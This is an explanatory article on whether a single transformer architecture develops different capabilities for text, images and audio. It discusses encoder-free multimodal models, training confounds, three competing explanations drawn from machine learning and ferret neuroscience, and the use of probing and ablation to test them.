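# Can one shared architecture yield different capabilities for text, images and audio?

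## What it means for one architecture to take several kinds of input

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Engineers used to build a different kind of neural network for each modality. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable constants, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Most current systems use one design for all modalities, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. When a transformer can do a task in text but not in images, the kind of input is usually not the only difference between the two cases, so it may not be the cause of the failure.

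A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. A token is one unit of the input (a piece of a word, a square of an image, a short stretch of sound), which the network represents as a vector, here a list of a few thousand numbers. The network is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It then compares each query with the keys, converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Ignoring a scaling factor, this is softmax(QKᵀ)V. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. After the last block, a language model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and so produces its answer one token at a time.

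Nothing in this computation is specific to words or pixels. Attention alone does not take the order of the tokens into account, so designers supply position information separately. Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues (2021) showed in *Perceiver* how little such a design assumes about images. They attached a position code to every pixel and then shuffled the pixels. Accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection was 78.0% with or without shuffling. The accuracy of a convolutional network, an older image design that combines neighbouring pixels, fell from 73.5% to 39.4%.

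This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. If each pixel in a 224-by-224 photograph were a token, the sequence would have 50,176 tokens, and one layer would need about 2.5 billion comparisons. Most models therefore group pixels and sound measurements into larger units first.

### The sum 56 + 14, written, pictured and spoken

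Gemma 4 12B is a convenient example because it does very little to its inputs before they reach the transformer. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the trained weights, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it handles each modality.

The written sum "56 + 14" goes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the sum becomes at most seven tokens. For each token, the model looks up a row in a learned table of about 262,000 rows. This row is the token's vector, a list of 3,840 numbers.

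Software first resizes the picture to fit a token budget, which the user can set at 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. If the picture of the sum is twice as wide as it is high, a budget of 280 produces a grid of 11 by 23 squares, called patches, or 253 tokens. The largest budget produces 1,081. Each patch measures 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 6,912 numbers. The model turns these into a vector of 3,840 numbers and adds a code for the patch's row and column. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes this processing as a single matrix multiplication, the position code and some normalisation (rescaling that keeps the numbers in a steady range).

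Sound arrives as 16,000 measurements per second. The model cuts the recording into 40-millisecond stretches of 640 measurements each, and again one linear step maps each stretch to 3,840 numbers. A recording of N measurements therefore becomes N/640 tokens, rounded up (*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, 2026). A two-second recording of someone saying "fifty-six plus fourteen" becomes 50 tokens.

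All three versions of the sum are now lists of vectors of the same length, and all three go through the same 48 blocks. But only the text version has its symbols already recognised when the first block begins. The written digit 5 always produces the same table row. A pictured 5 produces different numbers in every typeface, and a patch boundary may cut through it. The spoken sum has no digits, only syllables spread over several tokens.

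### Models with an encoder and models without

Most multimodal models put an encoder between the raw input and the main network. The other Gemma 4 models do this, with vision encoders of 150 or 550 million weights, and the two smallest also have an audio encoder of 305 million. The larger vision encoder is a 27-layer transformer that exchanges information between patches of 16 by 16 pixels before merging each block of nine into one token for the main network. A token from the encoder can therefore carry information about the rest of the picture, while a token in the 12B model starts out with only the contents of its own square.

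A model without a separate encoder can still learn to do an encoder's job. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same speech recordings alongside different texts and images. Through the first 12 layers, the vectors for the speech hardly changed when the accompanying text and images did, much as if a separate audio encoder had produced them. The researchers interpret this to mean that the early layers had learned to act as an audio encoder.

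The idea of a shared body for many modalities predates all these models. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, trained a single network on eight tasks, including speech recognition, image classification and translation, with small "modality nets" converting each input into a common format. Its body combined attention with convolutions, so it was not a transformer in today's sense. The Perceiver of 2021 handled images, sound and three-dimensional point clouds with essentially the same design. Fuyu in 2023 and EVE in 2024 fed image patches straight into a language model, according to the history in *From Pixels to Words* (2026). Harwath and colleagues count Gemma 4 12B and Inkling as the first large open-weight models to do without encoders for text, images and audio together. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has a mixture-of-experts design that uses 41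 billion of its 975 billion weights at a time. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) gives its training data as 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Developers of closed models disclose less. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says little more than that the model is a transformer with "native multimodal support".

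### Three questions that sound like one

"The same network" can mean a shared architecture, where only the design is common, or shared weights, where one trained network processes several modalities. This leads to three questions, depending on which is meant and whether the comparison concerns training or use.

In one sense, an architecture takes several kinds of input when researchers train a separate copy of it on each modality, as Jaegle and colleagues did with photographs, sound clips and point clouds. The copies share no learned weights. Their abilities differ, as expected, because a network trained to name objects in photographs has no chance to learn the sound of a siren. It is still unclear whether the copies learn similar things in some deeper sense, and whether the design suits one kind of input better than another.

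One architecture can also take several kinds of input through joint training, in which one set of weights learns from several modalities. In *Omni-C*, Lau, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on images, sound and text and compared it with models trained on a single modality each. Such comparisons address how the modalities affect one another, such as whether training on images helps with text or the two compete for the same weights.

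The last question concerns a trained model that receives the same content in different forms. An experimenter can give Gemma 4 12B sums such as 56 + 14 as text, images and speech, and compare how many it answers correctly in each form. The weights are the same in all three cases, so any difference in scores starts with the form of the input, but the cause may also lie in the training data. If training included millions of written sums and very few spoken ones, the model will score lower on speech because it had too few spoken examples, not because of anything about sound itself.

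Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a design might learn equally well from speech and text when a separate copy is trained on each, but one model of that design trained on both might still fail at spoken arithmetic.

All three also depend on what counts as a capability, which here means reliable success at a kind of task under stated conditions, including the form in which the task is presented. The conditions can matter a great deal. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemma 4 12B scored 88.4 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about posters and charts, with up to 1,120 tokens per image, and 58.7 with up to 280. The same cut lowered the score by only 1.4 points on MMMU Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. A claim that the model can read infographics therefore needs to specify the token budget. The model card recommends the higher settings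 for documents and small print.

### What else changes when the input changes

Attributing a difference in capability to the input alone requires two cases that match in every other respect. Experimenters cannot fully achieve this, because some other factors change with the modality.

Omni-C comes closer than most models to a single shared architecture. Lau and colleagues used one transformer body for text, images and audio, and trained it on the same kind of task for each. The network learned to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one item and dissimilar vectors to different items, without labels or matched pairs of images and text. Even so, images and sound entered through separate small convolutional layers, and text through a linear layer. Position codes had two dimensions for images and sound and one for text. Each modality also had its own output layers, and performance fell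 when the researchers tried a common set. The training data were 1.28 million photographs, more than two million ten-second sound clips and the English Wikipedia, and there is no agreed unit for comparing these amounts.

In ordinary multimodal models the differences are larger. Five of them come up again and again.

The encoder is the most visible. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things that an encoder usually combines: earlier training on images, a set of weights reserved for images, and the placement of those weights ahead of the main network. Published models also differ in data, design and computing power, so comparing them cannot show which of the three matters. Brown and colleagues therefore trained every model from scratch with the same total computation. An encoder that started from random weights did as well as a pretrained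 one, so earlier training was unnecessary. Models without reserved weights did worse on questions about images, even after the researchers enlarged the main network by as many weights as the encoder has, while their scores on text stayed comparable. They fell furthest behind at reading printed text and charts, which is roughly the skill needed to solve a sum shown as a picture.

Raw patches do better in other results. *Tuna-2* (2026) describes a model without any encoder that reaches state-of-the-art results in both understanding and generating images. This shows that a strong model can do without an encoder, but the study with matched computation is better evidence of what an encoder adds. The Gemma 4 figures are consistent with that study. When the image budget fell from 1,120 tokens to 280, the 12B model, which has no encoder, lost about 30 points on InfographicVQA. The four Gemma 4 models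 with encoders, two smaller and two larger, lost between 9 and 19.

The second difference is token count. At a budget of 280 tokens, the pictured sum takes up at least 36 times as many tokens as the written one, and the InfographicVQA scores show that token count can decide the outcome. There is no natural way to match the count between an image and a sentence, though it can be kept equal between two ways of processing images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), an image becomes 256 tokens whether it passes through an encoder or goes in as raw patches, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) gives both routes one token per 32 by 32 pixels.

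The third is the training objective, the quantity that training improves. For text, it is nearly always the probability the network assigns to the correct next token; formally, training reduces −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). Images often have no objective of their own. In the common recipe that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, images and text alternate in one sequence, but only errors on text tokens count. This objective doesn't favour retaining anything about an image except what helps to predict the text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues gave images their own objective. They mixed noise into the vectors for an image and trained the network to recover the original, with a weight three times that of the text objective. "Trained on images" can therefore describe models trained to do quite different things.

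The amount of data also differs between modalities, and equalizing it would not necessarily make the comparison fair. Brown and colleagues mixed text-only sequences and sequences with images in a 70 to 30 ratio. Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found that vision needs significantly more data than language, so the same number of tokens may leave a network better trained in one modality than in the other. Many developers also add images to a finished language model, which has already learned a great deal from text. Tong and colleagues treat this as a confounding variable, because knowledge that came from text can be mistaken for something the model learned from images.

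The last item, and perhaps the easiest to overlook, is human-written labels. Text consists of human categories, whereas a photograph or recording has none until somebody supplies a caption, transcript or class name. When Tong and colleagues added video without captions to text, the network predicted text as well as it did with text alone, or slightly better. However, it needed pairs of images and text to answer questions about images. Brown and colleagues had another AI model rewrite their captions, so what their networks learned about images depended in part on how that model describes images.

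## Three answers to the question

Researchers who find that a transformer does better in one modality than in another can explain the gap in three ways. The input view is that differences in the input determine what a shared architecture learns. The convergence view is that capable networks learn largely the same representations and abilities from different inputs, so a gap means that a network hasn't learned enough yet. The system view is that most differences attributed to the input come from something that accompanies it, such as the encoder, training objective, quantity of data or test.

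The same results can often support all three. *CogGym* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of people in psychology experiments, using R², the share of the variation in human answers that a model's answers account for. Across all models, R² averaged 0.39 for experiments in text, 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. A supporter of the input view would cite this ordering, which also held in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between models and between experiments. A supporter of the convergence view would cite the best model, which scored 0.59 on text and 0.58 on images. The explanations *CogGym* offers include poor perception and difficulty with long inputs, since video takes up more tokens, and both fit the system view.

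### The input view

Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, made a case for the input view in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, a June 2025 essay in his newsletter *Learning and Control*. He wanted to explain why language models had succeeded where video models had failed, even though both learn in similar ways. Language models predict the next token of a text, and video models predict the next frame of a video. *Position* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the internet holds plenty of both text and video, and that video contains information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Yet by then language models had changed a great deal of everyday work, while video generation had mostly stayed in entertainment.

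Levine suggests that language models acquire their abilities by copying how human minds work, using what people wrote. People had already done the learning, and the models reconstruct a crude version of the result. He questions the inference that the mind learns by a method similar to next-token prediction. One might draw it because next-token prediction is simple and produces abilities that resemble those of the human mind, and scientists tend to trust a theory that is simple and explains a lot, as Hooke's law does for springs.

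According to Levine, video prediction had not produced the same results as language modelling because language models could skip the step of working out the world from observation. Suppose a mechanic writes that a belt slips because the pulley is worn. The mechanic has already picked out the relevant parts and identified the cause, so a network that learns to predict the mechanic's next words gets practice at diagnosis. In a film of the same engine, the belt moves but the viewer has to work out why it slips. A network trained on the film can predict the next frame well for a long time by continuing the movement it has just seen.

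Text also leaves things out, and some researchers think this matters more. According to The Decoder, Tong and colleagues, who experimented with separate objectives for images, regard text as a lossy compression of reality. They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, because the models have learned to describe the shadows of objects without ever seeing the objects. Levine and Tong's group disagree about which modality leaves out more, but both expect a network's abilities to depend on what its input contains.

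Video models have improved since Levine wrote. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) describes the emergence of reasoning in video models as another success for scaling, the approach of training larger models on more data. Solving a Sudoku would be strong evidence against Levine's explanation if the models had learned to do it from wordless video, but the researchers acknowledge that language has contaminated the training data of current video models, so some of the ability may have come from text. They also propose further training on examples of correct reasoning, much as developers train language models on written-out solutions. Any gains from that training would again depend on demonstrations that somebody chose as correct.

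#### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

An older argument for the input view comes from neuroscience. Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through a different relay. If surgeons cut off the usual input to a newborn ferret's auditory relay, nerve fibres from the eye grow into it instead. The relay's connections to the auditory cortex don't change, so the auditory cortex develops with activity from the eye.

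Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the rewired auditory cortex in adult animals. In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles. The rewired auditory cortex also had such cells, with preferences as sharp as those in the visual cortex. Cells with long-range connections to a given spot lay in about 12 patches, as in the visual cortex, compared with about 4 in a normal auditory cortex. But the overall map of preferred angles was less orderly, with 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which all the angles meet) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The maps came from four rewired and three normal animals.

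Sur and other colleagues also tested behaviour, as Mind Hacks explains in *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006). They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced this light as a kind of sound should have gone right, but the animals went left. Makin and Krakauer (2023) report in *Against cortical reorganisation* that when the experimenters damaged the ordinary visual relay, it made no significant difference. After they damaged the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could no longer respond properly to the light, though they still responded to sound.

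In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Hurley and Noë say that cortex "defers" when it takes on the character of a new input and "dominates" when it keeps its old character. The ferrets' auditory cortex seems to have deferred. The neuroscientist Nicholas Swindale, quoted by Mind Hacks, raised the possibility that cortex uses a general-purpose learning algorithm, which gives different results because the senses supply different information. This is almost exactly the input view, with "cortex" in place of "transformer".

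Makin and Krakauer accept the experimental results but dispute that the auditory cortex took on a new function. For such a claim, they require that the area has a new input, that it performs a computation it doesn't perform in normal animals, and that both matter to behaviour. The ferrets met the first condition through surgery, and the map of preferred angles suggests that they met the second. But the behavioural test didn't establish the third, because it only required a ferret to notice a light, which doesn't depend on a map of angles. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex applied a generic computation, signal detection, to a new input. The original experimenters had similarly suggested that primary sensory areas may all perform certain standard operations, whatever the modality. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the result would have been the same in the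 prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

Other rewired animals learned to discriminate between visual stimuli, which is harder than noticing a light, according to studies reviewed in *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* (Desgent and Ptito, 2012). Rewired hamsters with no visual cortex learned visual tasks as well as normal hamsters did, and lost this ability when experimenters damaged their auditory cortex. Signal detection therefore seems too narrow a description of what the rewired cortex does, although a somewhat richer generic computation could still explain the results.

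For the question about transformers, it doesn't matter very much who is right about the word "function", because a supporter of the input view expects a transformer to run a generic computation that produces vision from one input and hearing from another. Two other features of the experiment limit the comparison more. First, the map in the rewired cortex had only a quarter as many pinwheels as the visual cortex, so the tissue that received the input also had some influence. Second, the eye had already processed the input, and Desgent and Ptito note that the fibres from the eye kept their spatial arrangement in the auditory relay, so in machine learning terms the surgeons moved the visual encoder along with the visual input.

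If the input view is right, copies of one network that learn from different modalities should develop different abilities even when experimenters match everything else they can. Larger networks and more data of the same type should not remove the difference, because neither supplies the information the modality leaves out. Speech and text models, for instance, should continue to differ as they grow. The view would face a serious problem if a network that learned from video with no spoken or written words could reason roughly as well as a language model.

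### The convergence view

Supporters of the convergence view start from the fact that text, photographs and recordings all have the same source, the world. For example, a photograph and a written description of a dog chasing a ball across a lawn both depend on the same scene. A network trained on photographs has to predict something about them, such as the contents of a missing part, and it will do this best if it can infer that the scene contains a dog and a ball, and the direction of movement. A network trained on descriptions will likewise predict best if it can infer the scene from the text. If both networks succeed, they should represent dogs and balls in similar relations to each other, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

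The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which a team at MIT proposed in 2024. It claims that very different AI models are starting to form a shared picture of the world. Quanta Magazine summarises it using Plato's cave, where the prisoners are AI models and the shadows are streams of data of any kind.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that f and g preserve the same information about w, which is clearly true only in part. A caption rarely records the exact position of the ball, and a photograph doesn't record the dog's name. Levine's argument can also be put in these terms. Text depends on both the world and the writer's mind, m, so it is f(w, m), and a network that predicts text well will also learn about m. Apart from the choice of where to point the camera, a photograph depends much less on anyone's mind. Convergence could therefore hold for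 physical objects such as dogs and balls but fail for reasoning such as diagnosis and proof.

The other assumption is that a network must recover w to predict well. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, disputes this in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He discusses a transformer that researchers trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its internal vectors, so it seems to have recovered w. Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while no description fully determines a physical scene. He also cites a later analysis that found the network using rules that don't hold in every game. One such rule is that square B4 is empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, which is more about the order of the list than about the game. Networks trained on different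 modalities could each learn shortcuts like this and predict well without becoming alike.

A supporter of the convergence view can answer that shortcuts stop working as the data become more varied, so larger networks trained on more data should rely on them less. That is reasonable, but it makes the view a prediction about how networks change as they get stronger, and testing it requires comparing networks of different strengths.

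#### A language model that classifies photographs

An early experiment seemed to directly support the idea that learning from one modality prepares a network for others. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, an OpenAI language model trained only on text, and used it to classify data other than text. They left its attention and feed-forward layers unchanged and trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position codes and the constants that rescale vectors inside each block. These made up about 0.09% of the weights in the standard 12-layer model. Information moved between tokens only through attention layers that had learned from text alone.

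The tasks included sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST), computing nested operations on lists of numbers (ListOps) and assigning proteins to one of 1,195 folds. In a harder version of the photograph task, every pixel was a separate token. Lu and colleagues reported that the fixed language model did about as well as transformers trained fully on each task. On CIFAR-10 it scored 72.1% against 70.3%, but the fixed model was a 36-layer GPT-2 and the fully trained transformer had only 3 layers, because larger ones were unstable in training. The fixed 12-layer GPT-2 scored 68.2%.

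To find out how much training on text had contributed, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer trained on labelled photographs and with one whose fixed weights were random. The accuracies below are all for models of the standard size.

| Task | Fixed weights from text | Fixed weights from images | Fixed random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 91.7% |
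| Photographs | 68.2% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Photographs, one pixel per token | 38.6% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 7.5% | 9.3% |

The scores in the random column are surprisingly high, so the transformer design accounts for much of the performance before any learning from text. Text-trained weights do better than random weights in every row, as the convergence view predicts. But image-trained weights do better than text-trained ones on photographs, and worse than random ones on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins may resemble language, since both consist of discrete units with something like a grammar. That explanation belongs to the input view. The comparison is imperfect because the image model also differed from GPT-2 in design details and training objective.

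Part of the benefit of pretraining on text may have little to do with knowledge. Lu and colleagues also gave a transformer random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's weights. On the handwritten digits it scored 97.2%, compared with 91.7% for ordinary random weights and 98.0% for GPT-2's own weights. On ListOps it made up about three quarters of the difference between those two. But on photographs it scored 56.5%, below ordinary random weights, so a better scale for the weights can't be the whole explanation.

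The main objection came within months. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that Lu and colleagues' results depended on the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. Lu and colleagues had used 0.001 for nearly every task. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks, three times each, and chose the best rate for each type of model. On CIFAR-10, a transformer fully trained from random weights reached 77.8% accuracy, while the fixed language model reached 66.3%. On ListOps the figures were 57.6% and 46.1%. At 0.001, the fully trainable models had been close to the point where their training collapses and the fixed models had not, so that rate had favoured the fixed models.

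Rothermel and colleagues also found two errors in the original code for the ListOps test. It cut off every sequence after 512 tokens, although some were 2,000 tokens long, and it dropped the closing brackets, so the long problems were impossible to solve. The researchers corrected both errors before running their own comparison.

The experiment still gave the convergence view some support. In Rothermel and colleagues' results, fixed weights from text did better than fixed random weights on all four tasks, and by ten points on photographs with one pixel per token. When all the weights could change, a network that started from GPT-2's weights scored 67.8% on that task, the best result, compared with 62.0% for one that started from random weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 the two starting points were equally good. Training on text therefore seems to give a transformer some machinery that it can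 use on other inputs. This is a weaker result than the one Lu and colleagues announced, and it falls far short of showing a shared picture of the world. A network could benefit from having learned to compare distant tokens without representing anything about the world, such as what a dog is. Later researchers have been more careful. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024), for example, treats the idea that one pretrained model can serve as a universal encoder as an assumption to test.

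On the convergence view, networks trained on different modalities should become more alike in their capabilities and representations as they get better at prediction. Differences should remain where one modality lacks the relevant information. For example, a network can't learn from text alone what a particular stranger's voice sounds like. If strong networks differed from each other as much as weak ones do, that would count against the view.

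### The system view

The system view is more common as an objection to particular experiments than as a general theory. Its supporters note that changing the modality usually changes other things too, and argue that any one of those changes, or the design of the test, could produce the whole gap.

Lu and colleagues' conclusion about what text teaches a transformer depended on one training setting, the learning rate. On ListOps, Rothermel and colleagues found that the models ranked in a different order at each rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001. An experimenter who used the same data and architecture but chose another rate would have published a different finding about text and images.

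Spiegel argues more broadly that a model with a good understanding of the visual world, which contains writing and traffic signs, shouldn't need one architecture for images and another for text. Developers often train a separate component for each modality and then join the components so that text and images share a space of internal vectors. But Spiegel thinks a vector's meaning depends partly on what the output components do with it. If those components learned from different objectives, the same concept may work differently in text and in images. He also attributes part of models' difficulty with counting the letters in a word to their inability to see what they write. The tokenizer removes the letters before the first block, so this failure doesn't show that text is a poor source of information about spelling.

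Human-written labels are another possible explanation for the difference. For years, many of the best vision systems learned from photographs with captions or class names, which suggested that images teach a network less than text does unless words accompany them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that visual representations learned without any language now match those learned with it. If so, the earlier dependence on words came at least partly from the training methods of the time. That would not show that training without words also produces reasoning, the ability Levine wanted to explain.

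Test scores can be misleading. The same review cites evidence that models often answer questions about an image without using it, and that audio models answer questions about a voice from a transcript of the words. A high score on an audio test may therefore measure skill with text, and two modalities may appear equal because the model ignores one of them. A low score can also mislead, as when Gemma 4 12B has too few tokens to read a chart.

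The system view's own weakness is that it can be too easy to defend. No experiment matches everything, so a supporter can always blame a remaining gap on some other factor. The view also needs a boundary between the input and what accompanies it, and that boundary is not always clear. Levine says that text is special because people put their thoughts into it. One could describe this as a property of the input or as a very large supply of human labels, and which view gets the credit depends on the wording. Supporters can avoid the first problem by naming the component they suspect before the experiment. If they are right, the gap should shrink when the experimenter changes that component, such as the encoder, the resolution or the mix of data, and leaves the content alone. A gap that stays the same size through many such changes would be evidence for the input view.

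### What each view predicts

Some results fit more than one view, and it takes a further experiment to separate them. If a model solves 56 + 14 as text but fails on a picture of the same sum, the result fits both the input view and the system view. To tell which is right, an experimenter has to sharpen the picture, or add pictured sums to the training data, and see whether the gap closes. Similar internal vectors in a vision network and a language network fit the convergence view, but if the vision network learned from captions, the similarity may have come from the words. Different views can also be right about different capabilities. For example, the ability to recognise a dog may converge across modalities while arithmetic depends on the encoder.

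| Experiment | Input view | Convergence view | System view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training: one design, a new copy for each modality | The copies learn different things, and matching the amount of data and computation does not remove the difference | The copies become more alike, inside and in their abilities, as they get better at prediction | The differences shrink when the encoder, objective, labels and training settings match |
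| Joint training: one set of weights for several modalities | Each modality adds abilities that the others can't supply, and dissimilar modalities may compete for weights | Learning from one modality helps with the others, more so in stronger networks | Help or competition depends on the recipe, such as the data mix or the number of weights reserved for each modality |
| Matched questions: the same content as text, image or sound | A performance gap remains in strong models and follows the modality | The gap closes as models improve, if each version contains the same information | The gap changes with resolution, token count, typeface, or practice with that format |
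| Internal circuits: which components do the work | Different components do the same task in different modalities | After some early processing, the same components do the task in every modality | Circuits differ mainly where the encoder, the objective or reserved weights differ, and changing these changes the circuits |

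## How probing and ablation test the answers

A test score can show that a model does worse on sums shown as images than on sums given as text, but not why. To find out why, researchers often use probing or ablation. Probing means training a small classifier on the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, to see what information they contain. Ablation means removing or replacing part of the network, its training data or its input to see what effect that has.

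### Training a probe

Suppose a model gets 56 + 14 wrong when the sum is a picture. The encoder may have lost the digits, as a supporter of the system view might suspect, or the digits may have reached the main network and something went wrong later. To check, an experimenter shows the model several thousand pictures of sums, records the activations at one layer and labels each recording with the first digit of its sum. The experimenter then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations, without changing the model's own weights. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible digit and picks the digit with the highest total. The experimenter tests the probe on pictures that were not used to train it, where guessing would be right about one time in nine.

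High accuracy on new examples isn't enough, because a probe with plenty of training data can learn a task largely by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe with a control task that it can solve only by memorising. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, with 45 categories in all. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These categories have nothing to do with language, so a probe that predicts them must have identified each word and memorised its category. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

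selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the complex one could have got most of its score by memorising.

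Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can memorise more easily on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there. Comparisons between text and images could have the same problem, because a written 5 always enters the network as the same vector, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise than a pictured 5.

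*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real language task. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that it is unclear how to build a control task for anything larger than a word. Images pose a similar difficulty, since the same patch rarely appears twice. One way around this is to assign the random labels by position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control for language models that gives the same random label to all activations from the same place in a chain of reasoning. An experimenter could likewise assign random labels to image patches by row and column.

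Researchers can also compare a probe's results with those from an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It describes a probe on a version of BERT, a Google language model, whose trained weights had been replaced with random ones. The probe still distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones more accurately than chance. If a probe does equally well on a trained network and a randomised copy, its success is not evidence of what the network learned from text or images.

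### Information that a model has but does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the model. Belinkov explains that experimenters train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success does not show whether the model uses that information for its predictions.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from BERT's final vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict words. The researchers trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from the vectors, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always choosing the most common label.

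A probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. But after Elazar and colleagues erased this information, BERT predicted words with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before. The information was present, but the model's last step did not depend on it to predict words. Erasing part of speech, however, lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they studied, the researchers found no significant correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

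The phrase result has two limitations. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and when the researchers hid that word, erasing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Earlier layers may also have used the information before the researchers erased it.

The results also depend on the method of erasing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests and found that the original method removes much more than the target. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 779 directions, and removing 779 random ones did even more damage. A more precise method needed to remove only 41. With the precise method, erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by about 7 points instead of 21, and random erasure had almost no effect. BERT does seem to use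 part of speech, but less than the first experiment suggested.

A probe that correctly reads the digits in the pictured sum would show that the encoder kept them, but not that the model uses them when it adds.

### Four kinds of ablation

Researchers can ablate the training data, the input, the architecture or the activations. Each tests something different.

To test what a network learns from a modality such as images, an experimenter trains one network with it and another without it, then compares them. The network trained without images can be expected to fail at sums shown as pictures, so the more interesting results usually concern the other modalities, such as whether the network also gets worse at written questions about space. The experimenter also has to decide what replaces the images, because the second network trains on less data if nothing does and gets extra practice at text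 if more text does.

Removing a modality from the input tests whether a trained model uses it to answer a particular question. The test requires no further training. If a model answers a question about a picture just as well when the picture is blank, it isn't using the picture. However, a blank picture is an unusual input and may cause errors for unrelated reasons. If the question is about a sum shown in the picture, replacing it with a picture of a different sum is often a better test, since a model that uses the picture should now give the answer to the new sum.

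Researchers can test whether a component causes a gap by changing the architecture. They can leave out the encoder, or split a layer that all modalities share into separate layers for text and images. Brown and colleagues similarly compared models with and without weights reserved for images. Each version normally has to be trained from scratch, since a network that loses its encoder after training will fail simply because it never learned to work without one. These experiments matter most for the system view.

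An experimenter can also change the activations while the model processes a prompt. In activation patching, the new values come from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, the experimenter runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component matters for the difference between the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats this for other components. Patching parts of the network that process only English grammar has no effect, because both prompts have the same grammar. For pictured sums, a suitable pair would be 56 + 14 and 56 + 13 in the same typeface.

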